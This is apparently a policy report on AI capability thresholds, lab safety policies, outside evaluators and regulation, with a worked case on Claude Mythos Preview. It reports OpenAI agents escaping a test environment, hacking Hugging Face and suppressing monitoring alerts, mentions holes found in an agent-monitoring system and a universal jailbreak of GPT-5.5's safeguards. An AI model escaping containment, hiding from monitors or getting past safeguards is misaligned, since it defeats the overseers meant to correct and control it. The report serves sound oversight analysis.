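A company can also put safeguards in place as soon as it can no longer show that a model is below the threshold. This "cannot rule out" approach reverses the burden of proof and suits dangers that would do far more harm than a needless precaution.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stronger ASL-3 protections because its tests could not rule out that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model could do this. The protections include filters that block dangerous answers, continual testing for ways around the filters, and tighter security against theft of the model's weights.

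A company might not want to wait for a definite crossing, because test results can leave it unclear whether a model has reached the threshold. In trials that compared people's work with and without a model, the uplift was 1.82-fold for Opus 4 and 1.97-fold for the later Opus 4.5, according to Anterola and colleagues. Anthropic had set 2-fold uplift as its signal in advance. The trials were small and the results were reported without confidence intervals, so nobody could be confident that the true uplift for Opus 4.5 was below 2-fold. This uncertainty mattered less because the protections were already in place.

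OpenAI took the same approach with GPT-5 in August 2025. It treated the model as having reached the company's High level for biological risk, though it had no definitive evidence of this.

A year later, OpenAI applied the approach to Critical, its highest level for hacking ability. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, and it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet strengthened controls. On 1 September, it declared that Astra had reached the level. Waiting for that finding would have delayed the controls by 25 days.

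The approach becomes less useful as models improve. Once models pass nearly every rule-out test, a company can rule out very little, and "cannot rule out" no longer separates a model slightly above the threshold from one far above it. Provisional measures also tend to become permanent. Anthropic kept the weapons designation for Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and its July policy treats the ASL-3 protections as a standing minimum. That seems tolerable for filters on a narrow range of questions but would be much harder to justify for a halt to development, so a company that announces a "cannot rule out" finding should also give a date by which it will confirm or withdraw it.

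Anthropic has also used a milder version of this approach for automated research. In February 2026, it concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, but admitted that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". Rather than rely on those assessments alone, it published the kind of sabotage risk report that its policy required only after a model crossed the threshold. This was a sensible way to handle the doubt, because an unnecessary report does little harm.

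### How written thresholds fail

Some thresholds fail because they are too vague. Google DeepMind's "substantially accelerating" could mean 1.3 times the old pace or ten times, and the company can decide which after seeing the result. OpenAI's threshold is more precise, but it is based on the time needed for a "generational" improvement, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, and companies choose when to call something a new generation.

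A vague threshold can also be too easy to cross. In April 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that on a literal reading of its threshold for novel biological weapons, Claude Opus 4.7 and "many models already" gave the "significant help" it described. Anthropic said this reading didn't match the risks it had in mind, and in May it revised the wording. A model now has to substitute for the work of world-leading specialists, of whom there may be only hundreds, so that a well-funded team could design and deploy a weapon without recruiting one. The new wording is clearer about who is using the model and what they could do without it. It is also harder to meet, and Anthropic adopted it just after acknowledging that models had met the old wording, read literally. A company that revises a threshold in these circumstances should apply both wordings to its next few models and publish both results, so that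 outsiders can judge whether the revision clarified the threshold or weakened the company's commitment.

Precise thresholds can fail because they rely on one measure, which may miss a specialized ability, as the ECI can, or saturate, as METR's task suite did. For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum threshold that a model crosses by completing AISI's 32-step attack even once. The rule also has to specify the number of attempts, because a model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of completing the attack at least once in ten attempts and a 92% chance in fifty (own calculation). They could not set a comparable threshold for biological weapons because no existing test combines coverage of every stage from planning to release, room to score higher than the best models do now, and acceptance across companies.

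A company may also have no threshold for the danger that arises. Anthropic's policy has none for cyberattacks. The 2025 version described them as a possible serious risk but left the level undefined, and the February 2026 rewrite dropped the category. Two months later, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release, mainly because of its hacking ability, and said its policy did not require this. Anthropic used good judgement in that case, but written thresholds are meant for cases where judgement is under pressure.

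### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that under the original 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. The policy's best-known revision, on 24 February 2026, ended that commitment.

Anthropic's main reason was that the danger to society depends on what every leading developer does. If one company paused while others carried on with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the company that paused could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic therefore separated what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. For automated research, its recommendations to the industry include security that even well-resourced attackers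 would probably fail to breach. Its own plan is to complete ambitious security research projects, keep records of all critical development work, assess its models' behavior systematically and publish reports with outside review. It has promised to follow the stricter recommendations when it can be confident that its competitors are doing the same.

Anthropic (2026) presented the changes as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic employee, acknowledges that the move away from hard commitments would upset some people. It also points out that the policy had always allowed for revision if other developers didn't adopt similar rules, although it had been easy to think Anthropic was binding itself.

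The reasoning is sound but incomplete. Anthropic made the change before it faced such a choice, which is better than making it during one. But competition was foreseeable in 2023, and a pledge to pause is valuable mainly because it still applies when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage. The rewrite also came two weeks after Anthropic had admitted that it was struggling to rule out the automated-research threshold. This doesn't show that one led to the other, but it gave outsiders good reason to wonder. Anthropic issued four more versions by 8 July, so readers now have to check a version's date to know whether its promises are current.

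### The parts of a usable threshold

A usable threshold specifies a measure, a baseline, a margin, a deadline, a decision-maker and an action. Many existing policies lack at least one of these. According to METR's count, cited by Anterola and colleagues, nine of 12 company policies contained capability thresholds, and only eight stated conditions for halting development.

The table gives an imagined example for a company that wants early warning of an acceleration. All the numbers in it are assumptions.

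| Part | Weak wording | Usable wording |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | "AI capabilities" | ECI and a cybersecurity index, with a named harness and budget |
| Baseline | "Historical rates" | 14 ECI points a year, fixed until the end of 2027 |
| Margin | None | First response at 7 points above the trend, strictest at 14 |
| Deadline | "In a timely manner" | Test within two weeks of the end of training, decide within one more |
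| Decider | "The company" | A named officer outside the product team, or an outside evaluator |
| Action | "Appropriate safeguards" | Restrict access and inform the government, then review after 30 days |

At 14 points a year, the first response would come after half a year of extra progress instead of a full year. A model might occasionally score 7 points above the trend by chance, but a 30-day restriction is minor enough to accept that risk. Because the threshold in this example is based on accumulated progress, it would also catch the company that moved at four times the normal pace for a year.

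The margin and the deadline depend on each other. Anthropic's first policy required evaluations every three months and a safety margin large enough to cover a sixfold increase in scale between tests. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round three days late and that it couldn't confidently predict the margin with its methods. It extended the interval to six months to give testers time to get the best performance out of the models. The extra time may well have produced better tests, but models improve more in six months than in three, so a company that tests half as often also needs a larger margin.

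If the officer hasn't decided within a week, the restriction should start automatically. Otherwise, anyone who wants to avoid it can just keep asking for more evidence. Naming a decider outside the product team helps for the same reason. Grace compares this role to a fire warden, whose job is to tell others to leave.

The action a threshold triggers is the part most likely to determine whether people honor it. A company that has promised only a complete halt will be tempted to find that its model falls just short of the threshold, or to rewrite the rule. It would have much less reason to dispute the measurement if it had promised a month of restricted access instead.

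## How labs, outside evaluators and governments make the decision

A threshold works only if someone notices that a model has crossed it, and the company's own staff will normally notice first. The table shows what happens after a surprising score, from the first test to the model's release.

| Stage | Who knows | Who decides | Who can object |
|---|---|---|---|
| A high score during training | Training and testing teams | Research managers | Colleagues |
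| Use inside the company | Much of the staff, and any evaluators working there | Company leaders | Staff and those evaluators |
| Formal finding on capability | Senior staff, sometimes directors | A named officer, the chief executive or a council | The board |
| Testing before release | Outside testers, under confidentiality | Company leaders | The testers, who have no veto |
| Release | Everyone | Company leaders | Critics, regulators and courts, mostly afterwards |

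People outside the company can object at several stages, but the company makes every decision in the third column.

### Who decides inside a company

At Anthropic, specialists document what a new model can do, colleagues comment on the findings, and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final determination, according to the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The company also publishes regular risk reports on all its models. If it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those in the last report, it must explain how the new model changes the analysis. Under the 2025 version of its policy, the officer and the chief executive decided together whether to deploy a model. Before deploying it, they had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the directors.

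An officer can judge only the evidence they receive. Anthropic admits in the same system card that, late in its evaluation, it discovered oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model's capabilities.

Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he appoints, can accept or reject it. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process and can reverse the decision.

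Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework lists three councils that might approve the response when a model reaches an alert threshold: its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. The text joins them with "and/or", so an outsider can't tell which one makes the final decision.

Apart from some directors, everyone in these procedures works for the company. Other employees can object, but they may risk their jobs. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says all three broke its rules on handling sensitive information. Balesni reports former colleagues are now afraid to speak up,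 which would make staff a less reliable source of early warnings.

### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to understate

A company gains customers and investors by announcing a leap in capability, even a frightening one. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman, speaking about Anthropic's Mythos in April 2026, said "fear-based marketing" was probably the most effective way to justify keeping control of AI in a few hands. OpenAI competes with Anthropic, so Altman had an interest in making Anthropic's claim look like advertising.

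Companies feel pressure to understate a dangerous capability mostly because admitting it may force them to delay a release or pay for stronger security, and the admission can be used in court. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California sued OpenAI in November. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta's case also cites OpenAI's own disclosure that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts. Bonta would have had less evidence to cite if OpenAI had investigated less carefully or published less.

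A company's sales staff may want a record score in mathematics while its lawyers want a cautious statement about hacking. An evaluator can look for signs of these competing pressures by comparing the launch announcement with the safety report. If the announcement describes a leap in programming and the report describes only a modest gain in the closely related skill of finding software flaws, the company should explain the difference.

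### What outside evaluators could and could not check

METR has had some of the best access. Between February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let it test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. For a separate review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR received five passages left out of the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR tries to mark each conclusion that relies on this material so readers know which ones they can't check.

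That review also seems to have been part of an exchange with Anthropic. METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one covering changes it expected the company to make to the public report.

More time can reveal more problems. METR says one of its staff members spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR staff members and a researcher from another non-profit had only six days at OpenAI's offices, and OpenAI had initially offered two. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had so much material to examine that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Access to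 files is of limited use unless evaluators also have enough people and time to read them.

Epoch AI works mostly with published scores and publicly available models. It can quickly compare a new model with the trend, but it can't predict the next one. It also isn't fully independent of the companies it measures, since OpenAI funded the creation of the FrontierMath benchmark and has access to most of its problems.

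The UK's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, test some models before release. Companies take part voluntarily, and the public often learns little about what the testers were given. For example, Anthropic's summary of the outside testing of Mythos mentions "government organizations" and the kinds of risk they examined, but not how long they had to test the model.

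### The unfinished check of GPT-5.5

When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, AISI rated it the most capable model in the world on individual hacking tasks. OpenAI still made a version available to the general public, relying on safeguards that refuse dangerous requests except from people it has vetted. The decision to release therefore depended on whether those safeguards worked.

AISI tested the safeguards and needed only six hours of expert effort to find a universal jailbreak, a method that gets around them for a range of requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the final version blocked every serious jailbreak they had verified. But AISI could not properly test the final version. Transformer concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release, and that no AI company should make such a decision alone.

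AISI had just shown that OpenAI's earlier confidence was misplaced, which made the second check more valuable than the first. OpenAI could still reply that a missing check isn't evidence of a failure. Transformer accepts that the repaired safeguards may be robust, and that OpenAI also monitors users and bans those who trigger too many warnings.

More testing would also have been quick, since another two or three days could have given fairly strong evidence that the repair had made jailbreaks harder to find. Suppose that finding such a jailbreak takes six hours on average and that testers are equally likely to succeed in any hour. If the repair had achieved nothing, AISI would still have had a 37% chance of finding no jailbreak in another six hours, but only a 5% chance of finding none in 18 hours (own calculation).

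### What became of the September pledges

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that checks like AISI's come too late even when testers complete them. The Hugging Face attack arose during development, so a test of the final model could not have caught it. Such a test would also come too late for a capability jump that staff see first. Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company while it develops its models, could notice either one earlier.

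On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei pledged to bring in such evaluators. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and give them "employee-like access". Before either company had announced its terms, both sought considerable control over what the evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic then became more flexible.

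Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work under these terms. METR can see roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged information and the models' architecture. Not seeing the architecture could make a capability jump harder to interpret, because a better architecture is one possible cause of faster progress, and METR would need to distinguish it from AI doing more of the research.

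Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. The company has three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons section of Anthropic's August risk report, is in that tier. Someone who reads that an "independent evaluator" has examined Anthropic's models should therefore check the evaluator's tier.

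OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares METR's position at Anthropic with the terms in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
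|---|---|---|---|
| Team or duration | Six people, since October | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's risk assessors | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models and selected internal tests |
| Limits on publication | Narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question | Redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable | Redactions, and no results on models used only inside OpenAI |

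Transluce says its access is not "employee-level" or "employee-like". METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within it, but OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is narrower than METR proposed. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Korbak, one of the fired employees, said Altman's promise was an overstatement and that OpenAI was quietly withdrawing it. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment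 exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the terms don't meet Altman's pledge. That seems fair, since Anthropic has come close to keeping its promise with one evaluator, while OpenAI has started a useful but much more limited program. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow their pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

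The program is also poorly suited to detecting a capability jump. OpenAI's first assessments cover whether its models behave as intended and whether its safeguards work, and none measures how fast the models are improving. A jump would appear first in internal models, which Transluce can't write about. The board's Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's full findings, so a director might learn something the public would not.

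Delays before publication raise a similar problem. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix the problems assessors find before the assessors publish them. Such a delay is normal for security flaws, because early publication would help attackers. But a company can't repair a capability jump, so the same delay would often just keep the public uninformed.

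### What would bring a jump to official notice

Existing laws mostly respond to the size of a training run, the size of the company or harm that has already happened. The table lists the main duties and channels as of late November 2026.

| Rule | What triggers it | What officials learn | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Computation used in training, a Commission decision, or a serious incident | That the model exists, how the provider assesses its risks, and what went wrong | In force, with enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
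| California's SB 53 | Computation and company revenue, or a serious incident | Incidents, and summaries of risks from internal use | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Size of developer, or a serious incident | Incidents, within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| White House accord | A company's signature | Nothing automatically | Voluntary |
| US–China channel | An AI incident | What the other government chooses to share | Announced in September 2026 |

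Under the EU's AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks once it knows that a general-purpose model will take more than 10²⁵ calculations to train. This notice is a poor way to detect a sudden jump in capability, because every leading model is likely to exceed that number, and a model that improved suddenly through better algorithms would trigger the same notice as an ordinary one. A more suitable channel is the Act's scientific panel of independent experts, which can send the Commission a formal alert about a dangerous model. The Commission can also classify a model as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities, even if it took less computation to train.

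Since August, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the EU's AI Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, so it is less certain how far it applies to a model that a company never releases.

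California's law requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to send the state's emergency office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. They must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape control can count as an incident even if nobody is hurt. But the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to these duties and far less for the leading ones.

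None of these laws requires a company to tell officials whenever a model is much better than expected. California's summaries come closest, but a company could honestly leave out a leap in general ability if it didn't think the leap increased catastrophic risk.

Leading AI companies signed the White House accord on 29 September, committing to work with outside auditors or evaluators. The accord has probably had some effect, since ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presented its November program partly as a way of meeting that commitment. But no one can enforce the accord in court. The channel between the United States and China is for incidents, so neither government would have a reason to use it if a jump in capability caused no incident.

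Courts can act without a special AI law, though usually only after something has gone wrong. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. It alleges that in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI missed signs that its agents had already escaped. The Attorney General wants a judge to make the company change its practices and surrender the profits from them. OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has identified. The state sued about four months after the attack, and at the recent pace the time horizon doubles in roughly that time.

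### Company, panel or government

The table below uses the decision rule and some of the numbers from the discussion of false alarms: a 21% chance that a jump is real, a loss of 20 if nobody responds to a real one, and a loss of 1 for a needless year of restricted release. As before, the loss that a response can still prevent halves every three months. In this example, a panel takes six weeks to decide and a government takes six months, and both reach the right answer. The company decides at once but counts only a tenth of the harm to others, so it does nothing.

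| Who decides | Speed | Information | Independence | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Days | Best | Weak | 4.2 |
| Independent panel | Weeks | Good, if the company cooperates | Fairly strong, depending on who chooses and pays it | 1.2 |
| Government | Months | Uneven, but it can compel disclosure | Free of sales pressure, not of politics | 3.2 |

With these numbers, a slow government does only slightly better than a selfish company, because most of the harm has happened by the time it acts. A company that counted the whole loss would restrict the model immediately, with an expected loss of 0.8, and would do better than either outside body. The case for outside control therefore depends on how much one trusts the company to count harm to other people.

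In the most promising arrangement, the company automatically restricts a model that crosses a written threshold, and a panel decides within six weeks whether to lift the restriction. If the panel always decides correctly, the only expected loss is from a few weeks of needless restriction when the jump wasn't real, or about 0.1 (own calculation). A real panel would sometimes be wrong, but the arrangement would keep its advantage unless the panel was wrong quite often. The company also has a reason to give the panel information quickly, since it can't sell the model freely until the panel has finished.

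Panels already exist for narrower questions. OpenAI and Microsoft agreed in 2025 that a panel would verify any OpenAI announcement of AGI. When an OpenAI model produced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed conjecture about how quickly computers can solve certain hard problems, three experts agreed to lead the verification. Two of them had helped propose the hypothesis, so it would be hard to accuse them of wanting it disproved. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI accepted the experts' request to make all the raw data public. A panel on capability jumps would have a harder task, because the evidence would include trade secrets and would keep changing.

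It would also need someone other than the companies to choose and pay its members. Reuters reports that experts worry about evaluators' independence because Anthropic and OpenAI pick them. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, but it still depends on OpenAI to provide access and computing power and to approve its staff. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that embedded evaluation may achieve little if the findings don't influence decisions.

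Governments can give a panel what it lacks, such as a legal right to see the evidence and money from a levy on all large developers. They are less suited to judging each model. In April 2026, Transformer cited reports that the National Security Agency was using Mythos while CISA, the agency that helps protect civilian networks, had no access. It also cited a report that the Department of Commerce had dropped its choice of director for CAISI when he was already being introduced to the job.

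Governments have financial interests too. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that AI investment, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, helped turn California's budget deficit into a surplus. The state still sued OpenAI, but a government deciding in private whether to delay a profitable model would face the same temptation to protect its revenue, with less public scrutiny. The law should therefore set the panel's deadline and require it to publish its reasons, including any disagreement among its members.

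## A worked case: Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

No panel or regulator had to approve Anthropic's decision on Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic itself assessed the jump in capability, published much of its reasoning, and then released a series of models against which its conclusions could be checked. The case is therefore useful for comparing what an evaluator could have concluded at the time with what became clear later.

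### What Anthropic claimed and did

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview showed a "striking leap" in benchmark scores over Claude Opus 4.6, and announced that it would not make the model generally available, mainly because of its hacking ability. Mythos could find zero-days (flaws that the software's makers don't know about) in major operating systems and web browsers, and could often write programs that exploited them. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to organizations that maintain important software, on the condition that they used the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic monitored their requests but didn't block any, because people who defend software also need to find and test attacks.

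In its announcement, Anthropic made several claims that need different kinds of evidence. It claimed that Mythos was a large jump in both general capability and hacking, and that its gains exceeded the company's previous trend. It also claimed that AI had not caused those gains and that Mythos did not cross the threshold for automated research. It did not claim to have built AGI.

The jump in scores was probably real. Leaked answers and chance could explain only a small part of it, and an outside tester found a similar improvement on an unpublished machine-learning task, whose solution the model could not have memorized. An early version of Mythos rediscovered four of the task's five key insights, while Opus 4.6 found two. The tester estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find and implement what Mythos found. However, this was only one task, and it was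 unusually easy to check.

### Why one jump gave three slopes

Anthropic measured the trend with the Anthropic ECI (AECI), which uses Epoch AI's method but adds many internal benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable to public ECI scores. Anthropic kept only the Claude models that had set a company record, then fitted a line with one bend. It tried the bend at each of the three models before Mythos, and the slope after the bend was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the slope before it.

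*Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online summary of the system card, lists the ratio for each choice. The last column below shows the ratios that a pure level shift would produce (own calculation). It assumes that progress stayed at 15.5 points a year and that only Mythos scored above that trend line, by 5.8 points, a gap Anthropic published later.

| Bend placed at | Days before Mythos | Published slope ratio | Ratio from a one-off step |
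|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 61 | 4.28 | 3.2 |
| Opus 4.5 | 134 | 1.86 | 2.0 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 190 | 2.0 | 1.7 |

A one-off step looks like a tripling of the pace of progress when spread over two months, but less than a doubling when spread over six. The published ratios roughly match this calculation, so a one-off step could explain them without a change in pace.

The highest ratio is also the least reliable. With the bend at Opus 4.6, the later slope depends almost entirely on two models released 61 days apart, so a one-point error in either score changes that slope by about 6 points a year. Placing the bend earlier adds only one or two scores to the later period.

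The score for Mythos itself was uncertain because most of Anthropic's benchmarks were too easy to measure it precisely. Anthropic estimated the uncertainty by recalculating the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. The error bars were large but may still have been too narrow. For a simple average, leaving out a random fifth of the items changes the result only about half as much as drawing a new set would (own calculation).

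When Anthropic also varied the data and the method, the upward bend remained, but its size changed significantly. The company concluded that its progress had sped up in the period leading to Mythos, but said it didn't know whether this would continue. The claim that progress had sped up over that period was slightly too strong, since a single jump at the last model would have produced the same bend.

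### Applying a threshold for the pace of progress

Anterola and colleagues checked whether Mythos crossed their proposed threshold, a pace at least five times the baseline over three months or more. Opus 4.6 was too recent for this rule, so they compared Mythos with Opus 4.5:

(161 − 145) points / 134 days × 365 = 43.6 points a year

The baseline is the 16 points that Anthropic's models gained in the 357 days between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or 16.4 points a year. The ratio is 2.66, well below 5. Without the three-month minimum, Mythos could be compared with Opus 4.6, and the ratio would be 3.29.

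Anterola and colleagues read these scores off a chart and warn that they are imprecise. The error could matter, because Anthropic's own fit gives a smaller gain. With the bend at Opus 4.5, the slope after it was 28.8 points a year, or about 11 points over the 134 days, compared with 16 from the chart readings. Either one of the readings is off, or Opus 4.5 scored well below the fitted line.

This doubt does not change the verdict. Using Anthropic's slope would lower the ratio to 1.8. Counting from 24 February, when Anthropic's staff received an early version of Mythos, would raise it to at most 3.9. Mythos would have needed a score of about 175 to cross the threshold on the original dates (own calculations).

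A more sensitive threshold would have been harder to apply. The example rule in the discussion of thresholds restricts a model that is 7 points above the trend. Mythos was 10 points above the trend by the scores that Anterola and colleagues read off the chart, but 5.8 points above it by Anthropic's later figure. The rule would have applied to Mythos under the first figure but not the second, so a company that adopts such a rule should publish its exact scores.

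### Did AI cause the jump?

Anthropic's threshold for automated research applied only to acceleration caused by AI, so the slope ratios alone could not show whether Mythos had crossed it. Anthropic gave four reasons for concluding that AI had not doubled the company's pace.

The most direct evidence came from interviews in which the people behind the advances Anthropic could identify confirmed that they had made them without significant help from the AI models available at the time. Anthropic admits that this is also the evidence it is least able to support in public, because the details would reveal its research, though it shared some of them with outside reviewers. The interviews provide some evidence, since the earlier models were weaker and a researcher should know whether an AI system came up with the central idea. But people are much worse at judging how much time AI saved them on routine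 work, as METR's trial with programmers showed. The interviews also couldn't cover advances that Anthropic hadn't identified.

Anthropic also pointed out that any AI help in building Mythos came from earlier models, so the slope of the trend couldn't show what Mythos itself would contribute. This is true but not reassuring. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, argues that the reasoning is backward, because if weaker models had already sped up research a great deal, a stronger one should speed it up even more.

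Another reason was that some early reports of breakthroughs by Mythos had been overstated. In the model's first weeks of use, several employees claimed that it had made a major research contribution by itself. When Anthropic followed up, it found that the contributions were real but smaller. In some cases, Mythos had reliably carried out a plan that a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledges some selection bias, because it investigated only positive claims and would not have noticed useful work that nobody had credited to the model.

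### What a fourfold productivity gain would mean

Anthropic's remaining reason has caused the most disagreement. The company surveyed its technical staff, who estimated on average that Mythos made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic argued that this gain would less than double the pace of overall progress, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. It estimated that doubling the pace would take a productivity gain of about fortyfold.

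Redwood Research reaches a very different number with a simple model:

speed of progress = 2/3 × productivity^0.55 + 1/3

The exponent of 0.55 reflects the limited computing power for experiments. With four times the productivity and no extra computing power, research goes only about 2.15 times as fast. In the model, better algorithms account for two thirds of AI progress, and larger training runs account for the other third, which doesn't speed up when staff work faster. A true fourfold gain in productivity would therefore make progress about 1.75 times as fast, and a 5.3-fold gain would double it.

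Redwood Research considers exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 at least somewhat plausible, and the table shows how much the result depends on this choice. The first row uses 0.25, the exponent at which Anthropic's fortyfold estimate would be correct in this model. The figures are this report's own calculations, except for the first and last in the 0.55 row.

| Exponent | Speed of progress if productivity is ×4 | If productivity is ×1.55 | Productivity needed to double progress |
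|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3 | 1.1 | ×40 |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.1 | ×21 |
| 0.55 | 1.75 | 1.2 | ×5.3 |
| 0.7 | 2.1 | 1.2 | ×3.7 |

If the survey were literally correct, Anthropic could have been close to or past its threshold. The post calls this doubtful and gives a guess of about 1.55-fold for the true gain. At that level, none of these exponents brings progress close to double speed. The conclusion therefore depends more on what "fourfold" means than on the exact formula.

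Suppose a programmer spends 10 hours using Mythos to build small tools that would have taken her 40 hours by hand. She is four times as productive on those tasks. But without AI she might have skipped most of the tools and spent the time on something more important, in which case the company gained much less than 30 hours of valuable work. Redwood Research's model requires a stricter measure, which is how much faster everyone would have to work, in meetings and planning as well as coding, for the company to be equally well off without AI.

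Anthropic had not made clear which of these it meant. It explained in its next system card that the survey was an informal, opt-in Slack poll with 130 responses, and that quick reactions to such a question are unlikely to be reliable. The poll therefore provides little support for either side. A better survey would define the gain precisely, be limited to people who had thought about it carefully, and preferably be run by an outside organization.

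Of the four reasons, only the interviews address what caused the jump. The survey and the follow-up on early claims concern how much Mythos was helping afterwards. Anthropic's conclusion was plausible in April, but outsiders had to take the most important evidence on trust.

### How large the jump in hacking was

Claims about the model's hacking ability were easier to check. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) separates two skills that the debate often confused. Vulnerability discovery means finding a weakness in software. Exploit development means turning a known weakness into a working attack, for example by finding inputs that let an attacker run any program on the victim's computer.

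Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test exploit development, into one index. On this index, Mythos was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Even the low end is a substantial jump. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. The two intervals overlap between 3 and 5 months, so Mythos's lead over GPT-5.5 is less certain than its lead over the trend.

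The index had to correct for tasks that no model could complete. One of the benchmarks, ExploitGym, has 898 real vulnerabilities, but its creators estimated that only 60% to 70% allow the full attack the test requires. Epoch AI therefore treated 65% as a perfect score. It reports that any maximum of 50% or more would have given similar results.

Anthropic's test on the Firefox browser supports the same conclusion. Opus 4.6 had produced working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic then built a formal test from crashes that Opus 4.6 had found, with some of the browser's defenses removed. Almost every success by Mythos relied on the same two bugs, but Mythos still outperformed the older models when Anthropic removed those two bugs, which suggests that it had learned more than one trick. It could exploit four bugs, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and not reliably.

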